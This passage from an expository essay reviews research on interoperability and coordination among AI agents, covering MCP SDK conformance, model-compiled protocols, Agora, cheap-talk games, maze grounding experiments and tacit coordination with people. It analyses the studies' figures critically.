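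Most MCP developers rely on an official software development kit (SDK), a library that builds and checks messages for them. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the Python and TypeScript SDKs against the November 2025 version of MCP. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite. But *MCPGuard* also compared the specification directly with the SDKs' code, and confirmed 13 requirements that the Python SDK didn't enforce and 19 that the TypeScript SDK didn't, with only seven common to both.

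The official suite missed these because it mostly sends valid messages. For example, MCP requires a number between 0 and 1 in the field for how much cost should matter when choosing a model, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. The TypeScript SDK enforced such limits but accepted malformed web addresses in fields where the Python SDK rejected them. Two programs can therefore both pass the suite and disagree about whether a message is valid.

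Sun and colleagues also tested 32 public servers written in TypeScript, and all of them accepted malformed addresses in the opening exchange. A shared SDK thus has much the same effect as a common training source. Programs built on it behave alike even where they depart from the specification, and the departure shows only when they communicate with a program built on something else.

Tests help even less with optional rules. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) counted 275 rules in a 2025 version of MCP, only 59 of which bind every implementation unconditionally. One of the others recommends that a server announce changes to its tools if it has declared support for doing so. The TypeScript SDK sent these announcements and the Python SDK didn't. A client that refreshes its list of tools only after an announcement would work with a TypeScript server but keep an outdated list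 with a Python one. No test could fail either server, because a recommendation permits both behaviours.

### Language models as the builders

If models can write code from a protocol's text, agents could adopt a new protocol just by reading it. *RFSeek and Ye Shall Find* (2025) notes that an early system, SAGE, generated interoperable implementations of ICMP, the simple protocol behind the "ping" command.

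Emilov (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, tested the idea with current agents in mind. The work is a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and it used three models of one family, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Emilov built DelftClaw, a channel on which agents send each other protocols as prose documents. An agent that receives a document takes four steps:

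1. It checks that the required sections are present.
2. It computes the protocol's name from the text, so that a changed protocol gets a new name.
3. It has a model turn the document into code, which Emilov calls compiling it. The code may not use files or start other programs.
4. It runs the worked examples in the document and adopts the code only if every one gives the promised result. Otherwise the agents fall back on plain messages.

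The last step is an acceptance test, whose coverage depends on the examples. In the simplest protocol, echo, an agent that receives "hi" must answer "hi!". The examples for echo check only how a message is converted to bytes, with "hi" becoming its length followed by its two letters. The rule about adding an exclamation mark appears only in the prose, so a program that answered "hi" with "hi" would still pass.

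Emilov therefore tested behaviour separately, by running the programs against each other with ordinary and awkward messages. The main trial used four fixed protocols, for echo, content, payment and file transfer, each with a hand-written reference implementation. The models compiled them 360 times. Every compilation passed its worked examples and reproduced the behaviour specified for the reference. The behaviour score counts only programs that passed the acceptance test, but no programs were excluded in this trial.

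This is a strong result for written protocols, with two reservations. Emilov devised the references and test scenarios, with a Claude model helping on the experiment's code, so the tests could omit any ambiguity the author overlooked. Some of the programs were also identical, and identical programs agree even when the text is ambiguous. Depending on the protocol and the randomness setting, as few as 3% of pairs compiled from one document had different source code.

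The programs in the trial agreed fully on the messages and their effects, which the documents specified, but less consistently on the layout of stored records, which the documents left partly open. For the three protocols that keep records, the share of programs that stored exactly what the reference stored ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the protocol and the model. These differences did no harm because the records stayed private, but they would matter if agents started copying records to each other.

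### Protocols that the models wrote

In the harder trial, models also wrote the 720 documents, either designing a protocol from scratch or extending a given one. The model that wrote each document then compiled it twice, and a different model compiled it once. The table shows how often two compilations of the same document behaved alike.

| Protocol | Both by the model that wrote it | One by that model, one by another |
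|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

Here the acceptance test matters more, because only 84% to 89% of compilations passed it. Emilov doesn't explain how the table treats compilations that failed. They were probably left out, since the same-model rates average 88%, slightly more than the 87% of all compilations that passed. If so, the table overstates how often an attempt produces two working programs that agree. Two compilations would both pass 76% of the time if failures are independent and 87% of the time if they always coincide. For file transfer, the success rate per attempt would then be 60% to 69% when the same model writes both programs and 18% to 21% when different models do.

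Two programs that pass the acceptance test and then behave differently are a worse problem than a failed test, though, because nothing warns the agents. After a failed test, the agents know about the problem and can go back to plain messages.

The drop from 79% to 24% looks like another form of the mixed-team problem and is unlikely to reflect a lack of skill. All three models implemented the fixed file-transfer document correctly every time, so each can build such a protocol from a good description. The model-written versions may have been more complicated, but they probably also left more gaps for the reader to fill. A model that implements its own document is likely to fill those gaps the same way it did when writing.

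The design can't confirm this, because every pair in the table includes a compilation by the document's author. Having a second model compile each document twice would help. If those two programs agreed with each other but not with the author's, different habits would be the likely cause. If they also disagreed with each other, the document would be hard to implement. Models from different companies might diverge more than three Claude models do, but changing the model made no difference to the payment result, which is a reason not to assume so.

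### Publishing a training method

With Other-Play, developers share a training method that each team would still have to implement. Wolski and colleagues found almost no difference between pairing agents trained with the same variant of the method and pairing agents trained with different variants.

The variants differed in choices such as the number of network layers, the starting weights and how much future rewards count. The researchers trained eight sets of agents with each variant, and dropped any variant whose agents averaged below 5 points with their own training partners. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 4.61 to 5.17 within a variant and 4.75 to 4.94 across variants. These are consistent with a small difference, but not with one nearly as large as the collapse in file transfer.

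Dropping weak variants is like DelftClaw's acceptance test. A developer can apply either filter without a partner, and neither directly checks whether two products agree. The agents that passed Wolski and colleagues' filter did agree, but many file-transfer programs disagreed even after passing their examples.

The likely reason is that all the variants came from one team's reading of the method. A second team might identify different symmetries. In the lever game, a team that treated the levers' positions as shared labels would find no levers to shuffle. Its agents would learn to pull one of the 1.0 levers and would score zero when paired with agents that had learned to pull the 0.9 lever. A fair test of the published method would be to have several teams implement it from the paper without talking to each other.

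### Agreement that hides a gap

A developer who has a model implement a specification several times and compares the results will often miss gaps in the specification. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows why. One of its tasks is to return the maximum value from a list that contains whole numbers, decimals and text. Every implementation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

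In one study, three models each wrote ten programs for each of 378 short programming tasks that had been made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten of a model's programs behaved identically. In 23% to 55% of tasks, all ten behaved identically and were wrong. The three models are no longer recent, and the study compares each model only with itself.

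Agreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that a specification is complete. Having models from different developers implement it is a low-effort version of the IETF's rule, and probably a better way to find gaps.

### How far more detail helps

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested builders with opposite habits as their shared specification got shorter. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half the functions of a program without communicating. The instructions told one to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which are incompatible. The combined programs passed 58% of tests when the specification described the functions in full and named the data structures, and 25% when it gave only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent that wrote the whole program passed 89% and 56%, respectively.

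Detail helped the pair and the single agent about equally in percentage points, so the gap between them stayed near 30 points. The ratio between them fell from 2.3 to 1.5, the same pattern as in the earlier calculation with ten choices. Clashing habits don't explain all of the remaining gap, because the single agent could also see code that set up the data structures and the pair could not. The pair was also told to disagree, which few real builders are.

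Habits seem least reliable where specifications are most likely to have gaps. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, left requirements out of prompts and checked whether models met them anyway. Models reliably met 41% of the missing requirements, including 71% of those about format but only 23% of those that apply under special conditions. When developers updated the models, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

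Adding more prose also has limits. In the same study, models' accuracy on each requirement fell by up to 19% as the prompt stated more of them, though newer models may do better. Worked examples avoid some of this problem because software can check an implementation against them, even if the model missed part of the text.

For the airline seat, better text would be "until 00:00 on Friday, in the departure airport's local time". A worked example could add that a payment at exactly 00:00 is too late, which would help a builder catch code that wrongly accepts it. A reference implementation could settle cases that the text and examples omit, provided that builders agree to treat its behavior as binding, including any unintended behavior. If a customer pays half the fare on Thursday and the text, examples and reference implementation don't cover part payment, the airline may keep the seat or release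 it. The travel agent will be prepared for the airline's choice only if its builder would have chosen the same way.

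## Agreeing on terms when agents meet

Agents that can exchange messages don't have to rely on matching habits, because they can agree on a convention explicitly when they meet. For example, if no document covers what happens to a half-paid seat, the travel agent can ask the airline. Agreeing may take a single word, a longer conversation, or a written protocol that they negotiate once and reuse.

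### One word before acting

Cheap talk is communication that doesn't bind anyone and doesn't reduce the sender's payoff. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested a very small amount of it in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player hunts either stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. A player who hunts hare always gets 3 points, and a player who hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare.

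Everyone does best if all four players hunt stag, but a player should join in only if there is more than a 30% chance that the other three all will. If each of them hunts stag independently with probability p, then p³ must exceed 0.3, so p must be above about 0.67. A player who thinks each of the others is 60% likely to hunt stag should therefore hunt hare.

Some groups contained four different models (Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3), and others contained two pairs, each from one model family. In half of the conditions, every player broadcast one word before choosing.

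| Group | Cooperation without talk | Cooperation with one word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

A revised version of the paper gives 48.3% and 50.0% for the games with talk, half the original figures. The original figures are probably right, because the revision still reports that same-family pairs earned 30.0 points each, the maximum for three rounds, with no variation. The revision may have counted the broadcast as a second action in each round, which would halve the rate.

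One word took the mixed group from complete failure to almost complete success. But 73% of messages in cooperative rounds were "stag", and the prompt had already named the two actions "Hunt Stag" and "Hunt Hare", so the players only had to repeat a label they had all been given. Some tried "together" or "hunt", which fits both actions, and these words worked less well. In Hayler and colleagues' light-signal game, by contrast, the light had no agreed meaning, and different models interpreted it in opposite ways.

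Without talk, groups made up of two same-family pairs did 52 percentage points better than groups of four models from different families. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from one family may share habits that help them coordinate. But the difference may also come from which models were in each group. The mixed groups always included all four families, while each group of two pairs left two families out, and one reluctant player is enough to ruin a Stag Hunt.

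Some of these models are much more reluctant than others to hunt stag. El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, ran the same game over five rounds. In the condition where agents knew they could see only their two neighbours' words, Llama hunted stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, compared with 7% for Mixtral and 8% for DeepSeek. Two Llamas and two Qwens might therefore do well because both models are willing to take the risk, even if family membership makes no difference.

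### Talk without a ready-made word

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had copies of four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play four games in pairs, for ten rounds each. They left the games' names out of the prompts and called the actions A and B. In some conditions, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round.

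Talk raised the share of rounds in which both players chose A by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. Both choosing A is the best joint outcome in the Stag Hunt. Talk also reduced how often players changed their action between rounds, from 63.8% of the time to 18.9%.

The games without communication show that copies of a model can share a bad habit. In a game called Harmony, A is the better choice whatever the partner does. But in 591 of 600 games between copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, both players switched action every round. In most of those games, their choices matched every round, but both players chose the worse action half the time.

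Players therefore don't need a vivid word such as "stag" to coordinate by talking. But A still meant the same action to both players. A harder test would swap the labels for one of them, as with levers numbered from opposite ends. Even a clear and honest "I'll choose A" would then lead them to different actions.

### Who heard the word

A broadcast also lets everyone know that everyone else heard it. When El Mir and colleagues told four agents in the prompt that all of them could see every word, all four hunted stag in 70% of rounds. They did so in 5% of rounds when told that each agent saw only its neighbours' words, though each still saw two of the other three words.

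When the prompt didn't mention the restriction, all four agents hunted stag in every round even though it was still in place, so the missing word wasn't the main problem. But these prompts also left out the number of players, which may explain some or all of the difference, since that version of the prompt raised cooperation from 70% to 100% even when nobody's view was restricted. Still, the agents did badly when they knew that somebody might not have heard, which is much the same problem the two friends had when they separately saw the notice at Luigi's.

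Cheap talk also depends on players keeping their word. When one agent always broadcast "stag" but hunted hare, the share of other agents hunting stag fell from 98% in the first round to 43% in the second.

### Talk in a public goods game

Madmoun and Lahlou also report a game in which talk seemed to do harm. Each of four players gets 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor and 1.6 to the group. Players can then punish each other, paying one token for every three that the target loses. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5.

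The fall means that players who talked either punished each other much more or played shorter games. Higher contributions can't explain it, because they raise the average payoff before punishment. If players contribute a share c of their tokens, that payoff is 20 + 12c per round, which is 25.8 without talk and 28.5 with it.

Groups that talked may have played fewer rounds, judging by figures from another version of the game. With a multiplier of 4, full contribution pays 80 tokens per round. Groups that talked contributed everything and earned 480, which matches six rounds, not the ten in the rules. Groups that didn't talk contributed nothing and earned 192.1, which matches about ten rounds at 20 tokens each. If games with a multiplier of 1.6 differed in length in the same way, players earned more per round with talk (21.3 tokens) than without it (18.4). The reported fall in earnings is therefore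 weak evidence that talk does harm.

The multiplier of 4 also changes the players' problem. Each contributed token returns exactly one token to the contributor, so a player loses nothing by contributing, and the players only need to talk to get everyone to contribute. With a multiplier of 1.6, a player gains by encouraging others to contribute and then keeping its own tokens.

### Two halves of a maze

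In all these games, the players already had names for their options. Agents that meet without shared names have to agree on those as well. They use an exchange called grounding to check that they understand each other's terms in the same way.

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2025) tested whether 32 language models could agree on terms without a prescribed format. Two agents each receive a text map of the same 6×6 maze with a different half of the cells hidden, so together they have the whole map. They talk for up to 50 turns and must agree on each move before it counts. A third model then reads the conversation and works out the route, trying many possible notations so that the pair isn't penalized for using an unusual one.

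The main score measures how much of the distance to the goal the pair covered. If the shortest route is eight steps and the last valid position is two steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75.

In one conversation, two copies of Grok 3 describe the cells of a maze by pairs of numbers. The first agent writes (row, column) without explaining the order, and the second reads (column, row). The maze starts at (1, 1) and ends at (5, 5), which are the same cells in either order, so the agents can agree on the start and the goal without noticing that they read most other pairs differently.

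Suppose the first agent now proposes a move to (1, 2), meaning one step to the right. The second agent interprets this as one step down and objects, because its own map has a wall there. The first agent's map has an open path at the cell it meant, so it may insist. Both maps are right, though the agents seem to disagree about the maze. The outcome would have been worse if the second agent's map had shown a path below the start. The second agent would have agreed to the move, and the two agents would then have had different beliefs about where they were.

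Comparing maps won't easily expose the mistake, because a cell that one agent can see is hidden from the other. The agents need to tie the notation to something they both already understand. One sentence would be enough, such as "The cell to the right of the start is (1, 2)."

Two copies of Grok 3 wrote coordinates in different orders, so having the same training didn't prevent the mismatch. The model presumably uses both orders on different occasions, and nothing made the two copies choose the same one.

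### Alone, with a copy and with a stranger

In tests by Davidson and colleagues, about half of the models solved nearly every maze alone when they saw the whole map. When a single agent received both half-maps instead, about a third of the models did significantly worse. When two copies of a model each held one half, virtually every model did worse than it had alone.

The size of the drop varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini can solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it reached the goal in 1% of attempts and scored 0.39. Two copies of o3 reached it in 66% of attempts, and two copies of GPT-5 in 97%. All three models are from 2025, and GPT-5 had almost closed the gap, so newer models probably find mazes of this size easy. The older results are most useful for showing what goes wrong when a pair fails.

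Mixed pairs didn't always do worse than pairs of copies. The table compares some mixed pairs' scores with the average of what their two models scored when each was paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger model and weaker model | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first | Average of same-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
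| Grok 3 mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The main cross-company comparison paired Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 with each other. Averaged over both speaking orders, all six mixed pairs matched or beat the average of the two models' scores with their own copies. But most of the gains came from pairs that included Claude Sonnet 4, whose score with its own copy was artificially low because the grading couldn't handle copies that split up to explore separately. Six other cross-company pairs, each including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or Grok 3, scored 0.05 to 0.11 below their averages.

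Tessera and colleagues' mixed teams could also send messages, but all of them lost points. Mazes are easier for mixed teams, because an agent that has learned its partner's half of the map can plan the whole route itself. This only works if at least one agent describes its half clearly, which may be why pairs with weaker members did badly.

There is some sign that models from the same family share habits too. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 0.10 above the same-model average with its sibling Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.10 below it with GPT-4.1. But it also scored slightly below that average with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to send very short messages. Across a larger sample of conversations, the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower for copies of the same model than for other pairs. When copies did disagree, they were as likely as other pairs to disagree about notation or strategy.

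### What good openings contain

Davidson and colleagues had language models annotate conversations from 53 pairings and calculated a grounding score for each pairing. An agent can earn one point each for establishing the start and goal, sharing its map, and merging the two maps. The pair can earn two more points for merging the maps at the outset, or one for doing so gradually. Dividing the total by eight gives a score between 0 and 1.

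Across pairings, the grounding score correlated with success at 0.69. Stronger models ground more and also play better, which explains some of the correlation. After adjustment for model strength, model family, maze complexity and message length, a rise in the grounding score from 0 to 1 was still associated with a 0.30 rise in the maze score. Planning more than three moves ahead was associated with better results only among pairs that had grounded their terms first. These findings are observational, so an unmeasured difference between models could account for part of them.

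Agents also earn points for the steps they take, whether or not those steps work. The two copies of Grok 3 could have earned most of the points by sharing their maps and establishing the start and goal, even if they interpreted every coordinate differently.

Evidence from speaking order is more direct, because it compares the same two models. o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one example, o3 opened by specifying a coordinate scheme, describing its half of the map, giving the starting position and asking for the missing cells. GPT-4.1 mini's opening explained the map symbols and little else. In an example where o3 spoke second, it partly copied its partner's style and no longer tried to establish the whole map. GPT-4.1 mini likewise adopted o3's conventions when o3 went first. The first speaker thus tends to set the convention,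 even if it is a poor one.

Davidson and colleagues used this in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a cheaper one takes over. A single opening message from o3 considerably improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze when it wrote that message, so it couldn't have revealed the solution. The reverse order worked much less well. After two weak models had exchanged four messages, o3 struggled to rescue the conversation.

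If most of the benefit comes from one message, a published template might provide it without the strong model. The template would have blanks for the map and the starting position, and fix the order of coordinates and the corner where counting begins. Some of the benefit may come from o3 describing its map accurately, which a template can't ensure. An experiment could separate these two effects by giving GPT-4.1 mini the template and comparing the results with those of relay inference.

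### Where conversation still fails

Agents can also lose an understanding they have already reached. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents buy materials such as wood and stone from a shared supply, each for its private projects. If their combined orders exceeded the supply, neither got anything. They played four rounds, and each agent could send up to five messages before ordering.

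In one version, both agents can get their best result at the same time, so they have no reason to mislead each other. Letting them talk raised the share of rounds with the best joint result from 39.7% to 70.2%. The agents still missed it in about 30% of rounds, although each model could find the best allocation when working alone with all the information. Some agents lost track of which project or commitment a phrase referred to. Others stuck to an early proposal or split the supply equally when an unequal split would have served both better.

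In this version, all three mixed pairings of GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored slightly above the average of what their two models scored when each was paired with itself.

Yao and colleagues also tested what happens when one agent forgets everything between rounds. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, averaged over games with different degrees of conflict. But memory could also keep a pair from improving. In the version without conflict, when Qwen pairs had missed the best result and could have done better, they repeated the same orders in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent's memory was reset.

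If agents write down a convention they agreed on in conversation, they can still use it after losing the conversation, and other agents can use it too.

### Agora and the communication trilemma

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, designed Agora so that agents could write their own protocols. Their starting point is a trade-off between three properties:

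- Versatility means that agents can exchange many kinds of message.
- Efficiency means that messages cost little to process and send.
- Portability means that developers need little work to support the protocol.

"A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models" argues that no single format covers a wide range of subjects, runs efficiently and is easy to implement all at once, and calls this the agent communication trilemma. Britain's Open Banking standard is easy to implement, but it covers only banking. Semantic-web ontologies can describe almost anything, but developers must program their agents for each one. Ordinary language also covers almost anything and needs little programming, but a language model has to process every message, which is slow and expensive, and the messages may be ambiguous.

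Agora lets agents choose a format according to how often they have a given kind of exchange. For very common exchanges, they use existing standards with human-written software. For less common ones, they agree on a structured format, and a language model writes a short program, called a routine, to handle it. For rare exchanges, they use ordinary language, which they also fall back on when a routine fails or they have no protocol in common.

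The written agreement is a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs in order to take part. Its name is its hash, a short string that a program calculates from the text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different hash. A weather request might look like this:

```json
{
  "protocolHash": "7c1e...",
  "protocolSources": ["..."],
  "body": "{\"location\": \"London, UK\", \"date\": \"2024-09-27\"}"
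}
```

An agent that recognizes the hash can run its existing routine immediately. Otherwise, it downloads the document from one of the listed sources, checks the text against the hash, and either writes a routine or has its language model handle the request.

Naming a protocol by a hash of its text solves FIPA's problem with outdated ontologies, because an outdated copy has a different name. It also lets any two agents create a protocol without a central body to hand out names. But a matching hash shows only that two agents have the same text. Emilov's agents also identified protocols by their text, and different models' programs for file transfer usually behaved differently.

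### What the Agora demonstrations measured

In the first demonstration, an agent that manages guided tours in London asks another agent for weather forecasts. They begin in ordinary language and then negotiate a protocol. Under the protocol, the request contains a location and a date. The reply contains a temperature in degrees Celsius, precipitation in millimetres, and a condition that must be "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy".

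The agreement settles the units, where many programs would disagree. It doesn't settle whether the temperature is the day's average or its maximum, or what to report when a wet morning gives way to a sunny afternoon. Fog has no value of its own, so the weather agent has to choose "cloudy" or describe it in ordinary language. The agents filled most of the obvious gaps and left others to habit, much as people do when they write specifications.

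Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. The protocol therefore recovered its cost by the third use.

The larger demonstration had 100 agents, 85 of them assistants and 15 providers of services such as taxis and food delivery. They ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and could share protocol documents through three databases. Handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 when the agents used only ordinary language. As they shared documents, the agents gradually settled on particular protocols for particular jobs.

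The saving came from replacing calls to a language model with routines. Routines for a protocol published by a standards body would save money in the same way, without the agents having to negotiate first. The demonstration is good evidence for reusing written protocols, but weaker evidence for letting agents write them. It also provides little evidence of how often two agents understood a request the same way, because cost doesn't measure that.

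### What followed Agora

The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has the most similar design. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a layer in which one agent proposes a protocol to another, they negotiate it, and a language model writes the code. The agents then agree on test data and try out their programs together. Joint testing could catch differences in interpretation that each agent's private tests would miss, if the test data include awkward cases such as a foggy day in the weather example.

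The white paper acknowledges that negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code. If agents negotiated before every exchange, the overhead would be enormous. The paper therefore recommends saving and sharing the results, but leaves open how to reward agents for uploading a protocol or for choosing one that others already use.

*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) found that most protocols either specify one format or let developers define several beforehand. Of those it classified, only Agora and ANP let agents develop new formats while running.

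When Du and colleagues tested agent teams on questions about documents, teams using Agora averaged 6.27 successful tasks, about a third fewer than teams using A2A. But the workflow was fixed, so negotiation had little chance to help.

### The case against fixed protocols

Davidson and colleagues argue against relying on protocols such as MCP and A2A. Agents and their uses are multiplying too quickly for anyone to define a protocol in advance that covers every situation. Even if such a protocol existed, nobody could force it on agents that belong to many different parties. They conclude that agents in open settings will have to work out how to communicate as they go.

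The first argument is right about complete protocols, but a protocol can also set out how agents should handle situations it doesn't specifically cover. A rule that agents must explain any coordinates they use would have helped the two copies of Grok 3, even if the rule's author had never thought of mazes.

Even the maze experiment needed a small protocol. The agents took turns and wrote in text. A prefix marked the other agent's messages, a move counted as soon as both agents agreed to it, and the pair had to write "ACTI!" when it reached the goal. Some failures came from these rules. Cohere's Command A model often wrote "ACTI!" too early, and copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up because the instructions didn't clearly forbid it. Removing the prescribed format for coordinates gave the agents more freedom, but they could use it only because the other rules were fixed.

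Agora follows a similar principle, which Marro and colleagues call minimality. It specifies only what agents need to exchange and identify protocols, and leaves everything else to the protocol documents.

The second argument matters most for rules that work only if both sides follow them. For example, an agent gains nothing by following "Pull lever 4" if its partner doesn't know the rule. Rules for clarification can work without being imposed on the partner. One agent can explain its terms, ask a question or rephrase a request, and a partner that can hold a conversation will usually respond. GPT-4.1 mini had no special instructions about coordinates and still did better when o3 opened with a clear scheme.

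### A small core with rules for clarification

A fixed core could therefore contain a message format, a way to identify the documents that define any special terms, and a few rules about checking:

1. An agent that introduces a notation gives an example tied to something both sides can already identify, such as the cell to the right of the start.
2. The example is one that a likely misreading would change.
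3. Before an action that is hard to undo, the agent that will act restates the request in different words and waits for an answer.

The second rule matters because the most natural examples can be useless. In a 6×6 maze, 6 of the 36 cells have the same row and column number, so swapping the two numbers doesn't change them. A randomly chosen cell would reveal swapped coordinates five times out of six. The start and goal in the Grok 3 conversation, which most agents would check first, could not reveal the swap because each has the same row and column number.

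The third rule would help with the held seat, where repeating the message in the same words would not reveal a misunderstanding. If the assistant has to use different words, it may write, "The user has a ticket and owes nothing more", and the travel agent can correct it.

Current protocols give agents little of this, and Yuan and colleagues argue that the gap causes hidden problems when systems have to work together. A protocol could put at least the common checks into shared text.

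There is modest evidence that written instructions of this kind work. *PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o agents on four kinds of puzzle in which each agent had information or abilities that the other lacked. In one, an agent saw a sequence of abstract shapes and had to describe it so that its partner could reproduce it. The pairs solved 60.5% of 400 puzzles. They often repeated a failed approach or went ahead without checking that they had understood each other.

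The researchers sorted the failures into six types and added one instruction for each type to both agents' prompts. With nothing else changed, pairs solved 70.5% of 200 puzzles. But the instructions came from failures on the same four kinds of puzzle, so the gain might be smaller on other tasks. Both agents were also copies of GPT-4o, an old model. A newer model might gain less because it already checks more, and a pair of different models might gain more because they have more to clear up.

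Nearly 30% of the puzzles still ended in failure. Rules for checking are limited because an agent relies on habit to judge which misreadings are likely and which actions are hard to undo. A model that has always treated the first number as the row may not think that the order needs an example. If its partner has always treated the first number as the column, neither will ask which order the other is using.

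## Protocols between agents and people

Few people would read a specification before booking a flight, and most couldn't read a schema. People rely on conventions from their culture and experience. A British user who types "10/12" may not know that an American would read it as a different date, and a protocol that fixes a date format for software can't control what the user types. Either the agent has to share the user's conventions, or somebody has to state a rule in a form the user will see and follow.

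### Choosing alike without talking

Language models learn from human writing, so the options that seem natural to people may already seem natural to them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from a 2010 experiment with around 50 participants in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The experiment used 14 questions in each city. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players told to "pick" choose an option, those told to "guess" try to guess a partner's choice, and those told to "coordinate" score only if both players choose the same option.

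The study's coordination index is the probability that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n players choose option j, the index is

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Suppose ten players choose among five options, and six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0)/(10 × 9), or 0.4. Multiplying it by the number of options gives a normalised score of 5 × 0.4 = 2, which means that players match twice as often as they would by choosing at random. The highest possible score is 5.

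The main analysis pooled seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Under "pick", the models agreed with each other more than people did, because people followed their own tastes. Under "coordinate", the models did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. People in Nottingham mostly chose Saturday night, Florida from a list of places, and money from a list of prizes. The models split between two times of the week, tended to choose the first place listed, and most often chose chocolate as the prize. From a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number, while people tended to prefer 2000.

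More reasoning didn't help. At higher reasoning settings, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option works only if the partner sees the list in the same order, and the researchers had shuffled it.

Models from one family agreed more than the mixed group did. An instruction to consider local culture also helped:

| "Coordinate" questions | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
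|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, no extra instruction | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, cultural instruction | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, no extra instruction | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, cultural instruction | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

(The paper's text says that people still beat single families in Nottingham, but these scores put Llama ahead.)

The cultural instruction told the model that it came from the city in question and that its partner was a person from the same city. The standard prompt described the partner as another language model, so some of the gain may come from the different description of the partner. The cultural instruction could also mislead the model. With high reasoning, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 from the list of years because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

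### Agreeing with people

Players can score highly by agreeing with each other, even if they don't agree with anyone else. Telling the models to choose the most distinctive option raised their score on the question about places to 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had agreed on Florida, while the models agreed on Ontario, the only option outside the United States.

Aharon and colleagues also pooled people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the pool scored 0.54 below people alone in Amsterdam and 0.87 below in Nottingham. With the cultural instruction, the gaps shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

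The Nottingham result is worse than it looks. If half the pool's answers came from people, then a quarter of random pairs consist of two people, a quarter of two model answers, and half of one of each. The pool scored 2.18 − 0.87 = 1.31. Suppose the model's answers matched each other only as often as chance, which is a score of 1. The score x for a person paired with the model then satisfies

1.31 = 2.18/4 + 1/4 + x/2,

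so x is 1.03. If the model was more consistent with itself, x is lower. A person in Nottingham would therefore match this model about as often as by choosing at random, or less. With the cultural instruction, the same calculation gives at most 1.79, which is better but still below the 2.18 that people reach with each other.

People and models did better together in the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players occupy squares on a 9×9 board with several disks. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to one of the two players. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. Otherwise, both lose 20% of its value.

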